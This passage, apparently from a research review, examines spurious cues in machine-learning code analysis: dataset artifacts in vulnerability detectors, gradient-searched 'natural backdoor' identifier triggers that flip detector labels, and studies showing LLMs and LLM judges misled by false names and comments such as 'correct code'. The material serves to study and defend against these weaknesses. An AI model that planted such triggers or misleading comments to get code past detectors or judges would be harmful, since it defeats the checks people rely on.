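Testing thousands of tokens will produce some high scores by chance, so Gardner and colleagues divide their 1% significance level by the number of words tested. For their 28,000 words, a z-score has to exceed about 5. Sizes 32 and 100 pass easily, and 1,024 is borderline. Size 128 does not pass because it occurs only 26 times, even though 92% of those occurrences are safe.

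A large z-score is strong evidence that a skew exists, but the skew may be small. Size 100 has the most extreme score in the table, yet it only lowers the chance that a snippet is safe from 74% to 68%. Size 32 is an almost perfect predictor but occurs only 116 times in the whole dataset. A detector that learned every size in this table would still gain little, so most of the linear model's success must have come from other patterns.

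The score for size 100 also depends on a questionable base rate, 0.737. That is the share of snippets that are safe, but the counts are of buffers, and one snippet can declare several. The correct p₀ would be the share of all buffers that are in safe snippets, which Arp and colleagues do not report. If that share were 0.68, the score for size 100 would be close to zero and the score for size 32 would rise to about 7. The formula also treats occurrences as independent, but artificial test programs like those in SARD often repeat the same lines.

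More data from the same source won't remove a skew. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simple model of biased collection for two equally common labels. Whenever a collector draws an example that combines a certain word with label 0, the collector rejects it with probability *r* and draws again. Among the accepted examples with that word, the share with label 1 is

p = 1 / (2 − r)

If *r* is 0.5, the share is two thirds, however many examples the collector gathers. The z-score grows with the square root of *n*, from about 3.3 for 100 occurrences to 33 for 10,000. Patch-based labelling has the same weakness, although it doesn't literally work by rejection. If programmers in one project change certain kinds of function whenever they fix a flaw, another thousand patches from that project will repeat the pattern.

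In code, a single token can be real evidence of a vulnerability. The C function `gets` reads a line of input without any limit on its length, so any call to it is a flaw. Gardner and colleagues argue that in a true test of language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because the meaning lies in how words combine, but this is too strong for code. Z-scores can identify possible artifacts, but someone who understands programs still has to decide which correlations are spurious.

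### Triggers in clean data

Someone could use skewed tokens to steer a detector. In an ordinary backdoor attack, the attacker adds doctored examples to the training data so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever its input contains a certain string, called the trigger. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched for triggers in models trained on clean data and called the result a "natural backdoor".

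Their search starts with a random identifier made of several tokens. An algorithm uses the model's gradients to find replacement tokens that push more functions towards the chosen label, and repeats this until the identifier works as well as possible. Success is the share of functions whose label the model changes to the chosen one when the identifier replaces an existing name. For detectors trained on Devign, the results were:

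| Change of label | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not vulnerable" to "vulnerable" | 18% | 3% | 62% |
| "Vulnerable" to "not vulnerable" | 57% | 10% | 74% |

When the researchers renamed `device_id` to `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice` in one flawed function, CodeBERT's prediction changed from flawed to sound. Names therefore strongly influence two of these three detectors. It is less clear that the triggers are "natural", because a programmer is unlikely to put all five words into one name. `TYPE` occurs in about a tenth of Devign's functions, but `Token` occurs in only two functions and `Choice` in none. The detectors were also right only 60% to 66% of the time on ordinary functions, so many of their predictions may have been easy to change.

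To find out whether the triggers come from the data, Chen, Sun and colleagues looked for skewed tokens. They did this for two other tasks, code search and code summarisation, and not for vulnerability detection. Their z-score also differs from Gardner and colleagues'. For each token they compute the share *x* of its occurrences that go with the target word, then compare it with the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the whole vocabulary:

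z = (x − μ) / σ

This measures how unusual a token's share is but ignores how often the token occurs, so a token seen once can score as high as one seen a thousand times.

Every trigger examined contained at least one token with a score above 3. One trigger, `align_FN_loads_sam_filename`, moves code up the search results for queries that contain the word "file". Its skewed token is `filename`, which has a score of 6.5. Code with the full trigger ranked on average 31% of the way down CodeBERT's results, compared with 41% when `filename` was removed. Removing a token that was not skewed usually made little difference. However, the most skewed tokens had little effect when used alone, only slightly more than random tokens.

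These experiments show that skewed tokens contribute to the triggers, but they don't show that the skew is spurious. A function that contains the name `filename` probably deals with files, and a search engine should take that into account. For vulnerability detectors, the evidence that clean data cause the triggers is indirect. When the researchers retrained the CodeBERT detector with different batch sizes, learning rates and other settings, the original triggers still worked about 40% of the time. The training settings are therefore an unlikely cause, but the Devign data and CodeBERT's earlier training both remain possible sources.

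One fix, called unlearning, trains the model further on functions that contain a trigger but have the right label. It cut the triggers' average success rate from 38% to 2% for CodeBERT and from 68% to 1% for UniXcoder, without lowering either model's accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that it protects only against triggers that someone has already found.

### Which project does the function come from?

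If the two classes come from different sources, a model can learn to recognise the source. Arp and colleagues showed this by combining harmless Android apps from Google's official store with malware from Chinese app stores. The web address of Google's store was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app. When the malware came from Google's store too, the share of it that one classifier detected fell from 96% to 85%, and the share another detected fell from 88% to 73%. Arp and colleagues also found a related problem in data for identifying programmers, where contest participants had reused their own templates.

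Collections of source code seldom separate the classes so cleanly, but project-specific names can still have a similar effect. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Project-Specific Bias in Neural Code Models*, measured it for CodeBERT. They collected functions from 1,000 GitHub projects, with equal numbers of flawed and sound ones, and kept 200 projects entirely for testing. To identify words that are both predictive and peculiar to a few projects, they defined a score for a word *w* and a label *l*:

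Cond-Idf(w, l) = p(l | w) × log(N / N_w)

*N* is the number of projects, and *N_w* is the number that contain the word. If there are 700 projects, a name that occurs in only one of them, always in flawed functions, scores 1 × log 700, or about 6.6 with natural logarithms. If `malloc`, the standard function for reserving memory, occurs in 600 projects and 55% of its uses are in flawed functions, it scores 0.55 × log(700/600), or about 0.08.

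The researchers then used integrated gradients to see which tokens mattered to the detector. Names chosen by programmers for functions, variables and macros made up 52% of the vocabulary, but 87% of the top 1% of tokens by average attribution. Tokens with higher attributions also tended to have higher Cond-Idf scores. In one example, the flaw was that the program never released memory it had reserved with `malloc`. The detector gave almost all the weight to the programmer's own names and ignored `malloc`.

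The 87% figure may overstate the problem. Rare tokens tend to appear at both ends of such a ranking, because an average over few occurrences varies more than an average over many, and most project-specific names are rare. A second measure avoids this by treating each function separately. In 48% of the test functions, the three tokens with the highest attributions were all names chosen by programmers.

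CodeBERT correctly classified 81.7% of new functions from projects it had trained on, but only 64.0% of functions from new projects. Guessing would give 50%, so its advantage over guessing fell by more than half.

Li and colleagues' remedy, batch partition regularisation, processes training functions with similar execution paths together. An extra term in the training objective rewards the model for representing similar functions with the same label in similar ways. Comparing functions that have the same logic but different names is meant to teach the model to use the logic. Li and colleagues combined this with adversarial training, which adds functions edited to mislead the model.

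| CodeBERT detector | Known projects | New projects | New projects, after misleading edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.7% | 64.0% | 61.5% |
| Adversarial training | 82.1% | 64.5% | 63.3% |
| Adversarial training and the remedy | 82.8% | 64.7% | 64.8% |

The remedy made the detector resistant to the misleading edits but recovered only 0.7 of the 17.7 percentage points that the detector had lost on new projects. Two other methods slightly lowered accuracy on new projects. One gives less weight to examples that a deliberately biased model classifies easily, and the other trains the detector alongside such a model.

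This counts against the researchers' explanation that reliance on project-specific names causes the whole loss. If that were the only cause, a detector that was no longer easy to mislead should have improved more on new projects. The detector may have switched to other project-specific cues, such as how a project structures its functions. New projects may also contain different kinds of flaw, which would make the task harder for any detector. Chiu's results fit the second possibility, because even the classifier that used only measurements such as length and nesting did much worse when trained on FFmpeg and tested on QEMU than on a random split of both projects.

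A detector's threshold for raising an alarm can also be wrong for code from a new source. *X-LocVul* (2026) tested detectors on Big-Vul across projects, with thresholds chosen on PrimeVul. A simple classifier based on words found 32% of the flaws, UniXcoder 0.2% and CodeBERT practically none. Yet UniXcoder gave a random flawed function a higher score than a random sound one about 90% of the time, compared with 64% for the simple classifier. It could still separate the two classes quite well, but nearly all its scores fell below the threshold. A detector that fails in a new setting has therefore not necessarily learned only shortcuts.

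### Can one function settle the answer?

All these tests assume that a function contains enough information to decide whether it is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues question this. They surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection, published over five years in leading security and software engineering venues. They found that 88% framed the task as a yes-or-no decision about a single function, and that 53 papers used at least one of Big-Vul, Devign and ReVeal.

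The two researchers who audited the labels also examined whether someone could identify the flaw from the function alone in the 151 functions that did contain one. They concluded that no one could in any of the 151 cases. They had agreed on 98% of the cases when judging independently. In about half the cases, identifying the flaw required information about another function that the flawed one called. In most of the others, it required information about the values the function received.

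One example divides a number by an argument called `num_splits`, so the program crashes if the argument is zero. Whether it can be zero depends on the callers, which may rule it out before the call. `store_name` also depends on its callers.

The researchers then took 90 functions labelled "not vulnerable" and, for each one, tried to invent a reasonable program in which it would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82.

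Nong and colleagues report a much lower figure from another benchmark, where the code supplied was not enough to judge roughly one in six CVEs. The figures probably differ because the two studies use different standards. Risse and colleagues require certainty, and hardly any function is self-contained by that standard.

A detector can still be useful without being certain. A function that copies data without checking the length is more likely to be vulnerable than one that checks, even if some callers make the copy safe. A detector could therefore do better than guessing on legitimate evidence alone, but near-perfect accuracy would need explaining.

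To see how much the datasets give away, Risse and colleagues trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, using only how often each word occurred in a function. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The table compares its F1 scores with the best published ones. The other two columns are calculated from the paper's figures. One gives the score for labelling every function "vulnerable", and the other gives the score for flagging every real flaw and nothing else, given how many labels were wrong in the audit.

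| Dataset | Flag everything | Word counts | Best published | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Devign | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| DiverseVul | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

On Big-Vul, only 39 of the 100 functions labelled "vulnerable" contained the flaw. A perfect detector would flag those 39 and leave the other 61 alone. Measured against the labels, its precision would be 100% and its recall 39%, for an F1 score of

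2 × 1 × 0.39 / (1 + 0.39) ≈ 0.56

The calculation assumes that the sample is typical and that no function labelled "not vulnerable" has a flaw. With the earlier audit's more lenient figure of 54% correct labels, the result is 0.70. Either way, a detector that scores 0.96 on Big-Vul agrees with the labels far more often than it could by finding flaws alone, so it must have learned to recognise something else about the functions labelled vulnerable.

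Missing indentation is one possible cue. But word counts normally ignore spaces, and if the ones in this experiment did, Big-Vul contains another strong cue in the words alone, though the experiment doesn't show what it is.

F1 scores on Devign are almost uninformative, because flagging every function as vulnerable would score higher than the word-count classifier and nearly as high as the best detector. Accuracy is more useful. Labelling every function "not vulnerable" would be right 52% of the time, while the word-count classifier reached 63% and the best detector 68%. Word counts alone therefore achieved most of the best detector's gain over a fixed answer. Some of those words, such as calls to `memcpy`, may be legitimate evidence of a vulnerability.

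Risse and colleagues showed that a model can score highly on these datasets without detecting flaws, but they acknowledge that they have not proved how the best detectors reach their scores. Yet elsewhere they call spurious correlations the only plausible explanation. That is hard to dispute for Big-Vul. On DiverseVul, however, classifying by word counts did hardly better than flagging everything, while the best detector scored 0.48, so the detector had learned something that word counts do not capture. It could have learned to recognize the flaws themselves or a subtler artifact.

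## Are prompted language models swayed by names and comments?

A general-purpose language model can answer questions about code from a prompt, without training on the dataset used to test it. It therefore has little chance to learn that dataset's artifacts, such as missing indentation in flawed functions. But it has learned from a lot of code in which names and comments are mostly accurate, so it may rely on them even when they are wrong.

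### The same program under different names

Shen and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with Face/Off, their framework for comparing similar, anonymous and misleading names (the last from an unrelated donor program). The models had four tasks:

- say whether a function and a short description belong together, where half the descriptions are true and half belong to other functions
- rank functions by how well they fit a description
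- summarise a function in one sentence
- complete a function from its first few lines, which the researchers then checked by running tests.

The first three tasks used CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions with their documentation. The completion task used HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, with the problem descriptions removed.

The main prompted models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. All four date from 2024, so they were already old when the study appeared.

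In a variant of the matching task, the model had to choose between the true description and the donor program's description. The table gives accuracy on both versions.

| Model | Matching: original | Anonymous | Misleading | Choosing: original | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3% | 67.6% | 57.2% | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.0% | 87.6% | 70.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
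| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5% | 85.3% | 73.1% | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3% | 79.7% | 67.9% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

(Two other tables in the paper put GPT-3.5-turbo's matching score with anonymous names at 71.5%, which is its score with similar names in the main table.)

In the matching task, nearly all of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors were rejections of true descriptions. It accepted 57% of true descriptions when the code kept its original names, 35% when the names were anonymous and 15% when they were misleading. These drops are hard to interpret because a description often shares words with the names in the code, and renaming removes that legitimate evidence.

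The choosing task is more informative. Three of the four models did almost as well with anonymous names as with the originals, so the rest of the code was enough for them to find the right description. Misleading names lowered the same models' scores by 20 to 25 percentage points. Lost information cannot explain this drop, because anonymous names had removed the same information. GPT-3.5-turbo's 52.4% may reflect guessing, or the model may have followed the misleading names about half the time, since always following them would give a score of 0%.

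Misleading names lowered the prompted models' performance far more than GraphCodeBERT's. GraphCodeBERT had been trained on such names, but the prompted models were first given them in the test.

The choosing task offers only one wrong answer, so every error counts as an error towards the donor. Names from a third program would have been a useful control. The summaries provide some of the missing evidence, since those written from code with misleading names were closer to the donor's description than to a random one, though still closest to the true description.

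The summary scores are less useful because they measure word overlap with a reference text. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 18.8 with the original names and 15.0 with anonymous ones. It still scored 15.0 when the researchers randomly shuffled all the tokens of the original code, which destroys the program. A summary can evidently score fairly well by mentioning the right topic.

In the completion task, anonymous names changed the share of correct solutions by less than five percentage points in either direction, while misleading names lowered it by 11 to 29 points. In one case, a function meant to compute the mean absolute deviation of a list had names such as `even_odd_count`. GPT-3.5-turbo completed it with code that counted even and odd numbers, although the line it had to continue from computed an average. This is weaker evidence of a fault than it seems, because the first lines of a function do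 not determine the rest, and its name is often the best available statement of what the programmer wants.

GPT-3.5-turbo was also sensitive to changes unrelated to names. Adding a block of code that never runs lowered its matching score from 78.3% to 64.0%, a larger drop than anonymous names caused. The other three models lost less than one point. Some of GPT-3.5-turbo's losses in the other tests may therefore reflect a general weakness with unusual code.

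### When the rest of the code is enough

Names had much less effect in the type-inference control, in which three models chose among 15 possible types for each of 317 variables from 217 Python projects. The models saw each variable with its real name, with a placeholder, and with a name that suggested a different type.

Accuracy changed by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points, and no change from the original was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher with misleading names (84.9%) than with the originals (82.6%).

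Shen and colleagues take this as a limit on their main finding. But this experiment changed only one name per program, whereas the main tests changed many. Most of the variables also had simple types, such as numbers, that are easy to recognise. The small effect could be due to the sufficient evidence, the weaker change or the easier task.

### Warnings and retraining

A warning should help if models follow wrong names because nothing tells them that the names are wrong. For the summarisation task, Shen and colleagues tried adding examples of renamed programs with correct summaries. They also tried telling the model that the names might have been altered and asking it to replace them with placeholders before summarising the code. Both methods improved some summaries of misleadingly named code and had little effect on ordinary code. But GPT-3.5-turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 still scored lower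 on misleadingly named code than on code with anonymous names. The scores should have matched if the models had replaced the names and then ignored the old ones.

The researchers also trained three smaller models on different versions of the code. These are the summary scores for CodeT5:

| Training data | Test: original names | Test: anonymous names | Test: misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 22.6 | 16.8 | 11.7 |
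| Anonymous names | 20.9 | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| Half of each | 22.7 | 19.3 | 12.3 |

CodeBERT and a small DeepSeek model followed the same pattern. Training on a mixture preserved nearly all of their performance on ordinary code and made them better at handling code without names, but it gave little protection against misleading names. This is probably because the real names in the mixed training data were always accurate, so the models could learn to work without names but had no examples from which to learn that a name could be wrong.

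### False comments and step-by-step reasoning

A model describing code can reasonably use names as evidence to some extent, but it doesn't need them to predict a program's output if it works through the program correctly. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 17 language models 1,279 questions about short Python programs. Many of the questions required the exact output for a given input.

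When the models had to answer immediately, placeholder names lowered their accuracy at predicting outputs by an average of 8.2 percentage points on programs written by people. The loss was only 2.4 points on a second set of model-generated programs, whose functions already had the uninformative name `f`.

False text inside the code lowered scores more. Comments that contradicted the program lowered them by an average of 13.5 points across the two sets, and printed messages with similar content lowered them by 13.3. A plausible but wrong hint about the result led to an average drop of 11.1 points, and a drop of 32 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the programs written by people.

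Telling a model to ignore comments barely helped when it answered without reasoning. GPT-4o was right on 64.5% of the test programs with no comments and 45.7% with false ones, or 45.9% when told to ignore them. When it worked through the programs step by step, it scored 94.4% with no comments, 87.5% with false ones, and 89.4% with false ones and the instruction. Combining reasoning with the instruction helped DeepSeek-V3 more, raising its score with false comments from 70.2% to 82.1%, still ten points below its score with no comments.

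Models trained to reason at length before answering mostly did better still. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 99.8% of these programs and lost only 2.7 points to false comments and 0.6 to false hints. But extra reasoning helps only if the model uses it to check the hint against the program. OpenAI's o3-mini lost 28 points to the hints on its most thorough reasoning setting, compared with 20 on its briefest. In one case, QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, worked out the right output, began to doubt it because of the hint, and ended by writing "Hmm" thousands of times.

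In *TREAT*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) used similar changes to test 26 models, including Claude Sonnet 4. Performance fell by an average of 14.1%, but because the models ranged from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, this average is a poor guide to how much the strongest ones were affected.

### Do people make the same mistakes?

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared seven language models with 50 computer science students from an earlier study. Both groups predicted the output of 20 short Python and JavaScript functions, in their original form and in several obfuscated versions. The table shows the two strongest models.

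| | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |

Both models reason before answering, and both show the same pattern as in the choosing task. Uninformative names barely lowered their accuracy, but misleading names lowered it by 11 to 12 points. With misleading names, the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 58% to 38% in JavaScript but only from 70% to 65% in Python. The models' scores are averages over 21 prompts, some of which allowed very little reasoning, so the scores understate what the models could do under good conditions.

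Le and colleagues conclude that experienced programmers rely less on names and more on the structure of the code, because these programmers' accuracy rose when the names were misleading. Judging from the published percentages, this result rests on only 27 answers, 15 of them correct, so the rise from 40.5% could easily be chance. Accuracy across all the students fell by only two or three points, which is better evidence that misleading names affected the students less than they affected the models.

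The researchers also looked for confident mistakes. They measured a model's confidence in each answer by the average log-probability the model gave to the answer's tokens. They counted a wrong answer as highly confident if its score was at least one standard deviation above the average for that model and condition.

With misleading names, confident errors were most common when the new names were especially far in meaning from the originals and the model's uncertainty was concentrated on the names as it wrote its answer. In this group, 10.0% of the answers were confident errors and accuracy was 21%, compared with 5.0% and 32% where both measures were low.

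The figures for confident errors amount to about 8 answers out of 80 and 10 out of 202, so they are weak evidence. Misleading names also didn't generally make the models more confident in their mistakes. Confidence in wrong answers was higher with misleading names than with uninformative ones on 24 of the 50 problems in this part of the study, and lower on 26. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to much larger models.

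### Wrong names in Claude Opus 4.6's reconstructions

A more capable model can interpret a program correctly and still repeat its misleading names. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 in March and April 2026. The model had to restore readable JavaScript from the output of an obfuscator, which scrambles a program's structure and hides many of its names in an encoded table.

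One program simulated a network whose nodes push each other apart. Before obfuscation, Guzmán Lorenzo had renamed the setting for repulsion to `attraction` and the one for damping to `amplification`. The other program searched for the shortest path on a grid and had similarly wrong names.

Given the first program in readable form, Opus 4.6 identified wrong names by following the mathematics and the structure of the data. False comments did not affect its analysis either. These were single exploratory runs, but they suggest that it depends much less on surface text than the older models did.

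After obfuscation, wrong names remained in all 13 ordinary runs on the two programs. But in 15 of 17 runs on the network simulation, the model's own comments or explanations described the operation correctly. In one type of result, a setting named `attraction` had a comment saying it controlled repulsion.

Asking the model to check the names made no difference. Guzmán Lorenzo tried four prompts, including one with a warning about deliberately false names and an instruction to compare each name with the algorithm. The model kept the wrong names in all 12 runs. When asked instead for a fresh implementation, the model used `attraction` in one of five runs and `amplification` in none.

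Keeping the wrong names is partly defensible, because they were the programmer's original names and someone restoring obfuscated code may want those back. That reason doesn't apply when the request is for new code. It also doesn't explain why the model kept the names after being explicitly told to check each one.

The model's corrections also depended on the other names, not just on whether each name was plausible. It kept `combustion` as a name for repulsion in all five runs when the other names were equally unrelated. But when all the replacements came from engineering, it identified the pattern and corrected them in all five runs.

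Guzmán Lorenzo designed the programs, ran the tests and scored the comments alone, knowing which names were wrong. The result applies to two programs and essentially one model. It still matters in practice for code classifiers, because a second model that receives the reconstructed code may trust the wrong names. In a small trial, fresh copies of Opus 4.6 flagged wrong names in two of three runs but never corrected all of them.

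There is no known comparable test of later models. The reasoning models and Opus 4.6 were less affected by false text than older models, so the problem is probably smaller for current models than the large losses in Face/Off suggest.

### Language models as judges of code

Judging whether a program is correct is a task closer to vulnerability detection than describing the program or predicting its output is. Developers use language models as judges when they have no tests to run, for example to choose between several solutions. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged affect the models' verdicts.

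They collected solutions to beginner-level programming problems in five languages, with 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each. They removed all existing comments, then made one type of change at a time. The judges received the task description and the program, and reasoned step by step before deciding. The table shows the share of Python programs that each judge accepted, with correct programs first and incorrect ones second.

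| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 37% | 80% / 37% | 64% / 19% |
| Comment that says "correct code" | 92% / 49% | 88% / 48% | 83% / 35% |
| Comment that suggests an expert author | 85% / 39% | 81% / 40% | 63% / 19% |
| Comment that suggests a novice author | 80% / 29% | 76% / 32% | 53% / 13% |
| Comments that describe the wrong task | 61% / 18% | 69% / 24% | 49% / 15% |
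| Random 24-letter variable names | 87% / 45% | 84% / 48% | 73% / 31% |
| One unused function | 78% / 33% | 82% / 43% | 61% / 20% |

Most of these changes moved both figures in the same direction. A comment claiming that the code was correct made every judge more likely to accept both correct and incorrect programs. For Llama 3.1 70B, it raised acceptance from 49% to 83% for correct programs and from 17% to 42% for incorrect ones.

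Overall accuracy can hide this. The "correct code" comment raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average accuracy across the two groups from 72% to 74%, because the model had been too strict. The comment did not make the judge usefully better at telling the groups apart, since anyone could add the same comment to a faulty program.

Surprisingly, random, unreadable variable names made the judges more favourable. In further tests with Gemini, one-letter names reduced acceptance, but names of two or more letters increased it, and longer names increased it more. Moon and colleagues suggest that the model may associate long names with sophistication. A simpler possibility is that unreadable names make faults harder to find, and that a judge accepts a program when it finds none. This would explain why acceptance rose more for incorrect programs than for correct ones.

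Unused functions had a similar effect when there were more of them. With eight, Gemini accepted 53% of the incorrect programs instead of 37%. These programs were also about five times as long, so the researchers could not separate the effect of length from that of apparent complexity.

Asking Gemini to write test cases before judging a program reduced the effect of some comments. Comments about the wrong task then lowered its acceptance of correct programs by 3 points instead of 11, but the "correct code" comment still raised it by 8. The prompt also reduced accuracy on unchanged programs from 72% to 67%. Gemini only predicted the test results, whereas running the tests would have given it evidence that comments couldn't affect.

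### What the 2026 audit adds

Misleading cues can also come from outside the program. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave judges pairs of answers to programming tasks, one right and one wrong. Without changing the code, they added notes to the prompt about the two answers. One note described the first answer as a refined revision and the second as an unrefined draft.

For two small open models, the researchers ran each comparison twice, with the right answer first and then second. This lets us distinguish better judgement from a preference for the answer that the note favours. The table below shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on code-generation tasks. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how often the model chose the first answer.

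| Note about the first answer | Accuracy, right answer first | Accuracy, right answer second | Chose the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 44% | 58% |
| It has a confident tone | 93% | 8% | 92% |
| It is a refined revision | 87% | 17% | 85% |
| It is long and detailed | 30% | 72% | 29% |

Over both orders, the model's accuracy was between 50% and 53% in every row. It could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, so the note almost entirely determined the outcome. If the researchers had tested only one order, they might have concluded that mentioning a confident tone makes a poor judge excellent.

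Qwen3-4B, a somewhat better judge, was affected less. The note about a confident tone raised its accuracy from 68% to 76% when the right answer came first and lowered it from 75% to 67% when that answer came second. Its average accuracy stayed at about 72%.

For cost reasons, Zhao and colleagues tested an unspecified version of GPT only with the right answer first. Its accuracy at choosing between test cases fell from 77% to 63% when a note attributed the right answer to AlphaCode2, a well-known model, and to 61% when a note mentioned that answer's rich formatting and trivia. Irrelevant notes therefore affect this judge too. Its gains under other notes are harder to interpret without tests in the reverse order, because a preference for the first answer would also produce them.

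### Is it rational to trust names?

Following a misleading name is arguably a reasonable mistake, since names are usually accurate. Face/Off deliberately creates programs that hardly ever occur, and a rule that works well on ordinary code may fail on them.

A simple calculation shows when this defence works. Suppose a model must choose between two descriptions of a program. The names point to the right one with probability *p*, and the model's reading of the rest of the code is right with probability *q*. If the two kinds of error are independent and the names and the reading disagree, the probability that the reading is right is

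q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

This is greater than one half only if *q* is greater than *p*. If names are right 99% of the time and the model reads code correctly 95% of the time, the formula gives 16%. The model should then follow the names, even though it usually reads code well.

In Face/Off's choosing task, accuracy with anonymous names, a rough estimate of *q*, was about 99% for the three better models. In ordinary software, a function almost never contains names that belong to an entirely unrelated function, so *p* may well be higher than *q*. If so, relying on names is reasonable, and the fact that these models followed misleading names in 21% to 27% of cases does not by itself show that they give names too much weight for everyday use.

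The defence is weaker when a model has reason to doubt the names. A prompt warning that they may be false should lower *p*. At *p* = 0.5, the names carry no information and the formula gives *q*, so a model that reads code well should rely on its reading. Yet warnings only partly helped in Face/Off, and telling models to ignore comments had almost no effect in *CodeCrash* when the models answered immediately.

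*q* is not fixed either, because a model can read a program more accurately by working through it. False comments lowered GPT-4o's score by 19 points when it answered immediately but by only 7 when it reasoned step by step. Trusting a comment may be a sensible way to save effort, but it is hard to justify when a wrong verdict has serious consequences and the model has time to check.

The value of *p* also depends on the question. Names are usually accurate evidence of a function's purpose, which is what the descriptions in Face/Off cover, but much less reliable evidence of whether the function works safely. A programmer who forgets a length check still names the function after its purpose, and an attacker can choose any name. A comment such as "correct code" is also weak evidence, since most people who submit a faulty program believe that it works.

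## When is coding style the right evidence?

A model that has to identify an author, or tell AI-written code from human code, is supposed to recognise style, so relying on style is not in itself a fault. The model may have learned habits that an author carries from one program to the next, or only something that happens to mark that author's files in one dataset.

### Recognising a programmer

In authorship attribution, a code classifier receives a piece of code and a list of candidates, and picks the one who wrote it. Bogomolov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2020), in *Authorship Attribution of Source Code*, mention plagiarism, ghostwriting and malware as reasons for wanting to know. The usual features are of three kinds:

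- Lexical features are the author's words, such as `user_buf` instead of `userBuf`, or a preference for certain library functions.
- Layout features include indentation, blank lines and the position of braces.
- Syntactic features come from the program's syntax tree, for example how deeply the author nests loops and conditions.

Princeton CITP's *Anonymous programmers can be identified by analyzing coding style* (2015) presents syntactic features as the key advance at the time. The classifier it describes picked the right author out of 1,600 about 93% of the time, according to Bogomolov and colleagues. Syntactic features also survive changes that remove other signs of an author's style, since a formatter replaces the author's layout and renaming removes the names they chose. *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (2015) studies the extreme case, identifying programmers from compiled programs,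 which no longer contain variable names.

### The templates in Google Code Jam

Much of the data for this research comes from Google Code Jam, a yearly programming competition. Everyone in the competition solves the same problems, so a program's topic doesn't reveal its author. If each author had written a different kind of program, a classifier could recognise the author of the accounting software by the word `invoice`. Researchers also test the classifier on problems that were not in its training data, so this seemed a fair test of style.

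Arp and colleagues found a weakness in it. They examined 1,632 C++ files from the 2017 competition, in which 204 participants had each solved the same eight problems. Most participants copied code from one solution to the next. They were working against the clock, so they started from a personal template of helper code, whether or not the problem needed it. A solution might look like this:

```cpp
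typedef long long ll;
#define REP(i, n) for (int i = 0; i < (n); i++)
ll gcd(ll a, ll b) { return b ? gcd(b, a % b) : a; }

void solve(int t) { /* the solution to this problem */ }

int main() {
    int cases;
    cin >> cases;
    REP(t, cases) solve(t);
}
```

If all eight of one participant's files contain a `gcd` function that `solve` never calls, a classifier can use that function to identify the participant without learning how they write.

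Arp and colleagues built a tool to delete unused code and used it to test two leading attribution methods. When they removed unused code from only the test files, accuracy fell by 48% for both methods. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained, accuracy was 6% below the original for one method and 7% for the other. The original classifiers had therefore relied heavily on the templates, even though the rest of the code identified the programmers almost as well.

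Some of the remaining accuracy may come from copied code. In the example, the tool would delete `gcd` but keep the `REP` macro, which the program uses, although both belong to the template.

### Habits and work context

Single-author projects are another common source of data, and in them each author corresponds to one project. On 40 such Java projects, a neural network that Bogomolov and colleagues adapted from code2vec identified the right author 97.9% of the time. They suspected that it was partly recognising what they call work context: the project's subject, its naming rules, its helper functions and the part of the code where someone works.

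To measure this, they collected the methods that each developer had added to IntelliJ IDEA, a development environment with many authors. They then split each developer's folders between training and testing in nine ways. The splits ranged from one where training and test methods could come from neighbouring folders deep in the project to one where they came from separate top-level parts. All nine splits used the same methods and developers.

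With 21 developers to choose from, the network picked the right one 48% of the time in the closest division and 22% in the most distant. The accuracy of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, fell from 42% to 20%. Random guessing would be right about 5% of the time, so some personal habits carried over, but more than half of the accuracy depended on where in the project people worked. Layout can't explain the loss, because both models take syntax trees as input, which leave out spaces and line breaks.

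The fall from 98% to 48% is harder to interpret because the first test used whole files and the second used single methods, which contain much less evidence of an author's style.

Accuracy also declined with time. When the researchers sorted each developer's methods by date and divided them into ten equal groups, accuracy on the group most distant in time could be less than a third of that on the nearest. The developers' habits may have changed, but the researchers acknowledge that the project had changed too.

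### From competitions to classrooms

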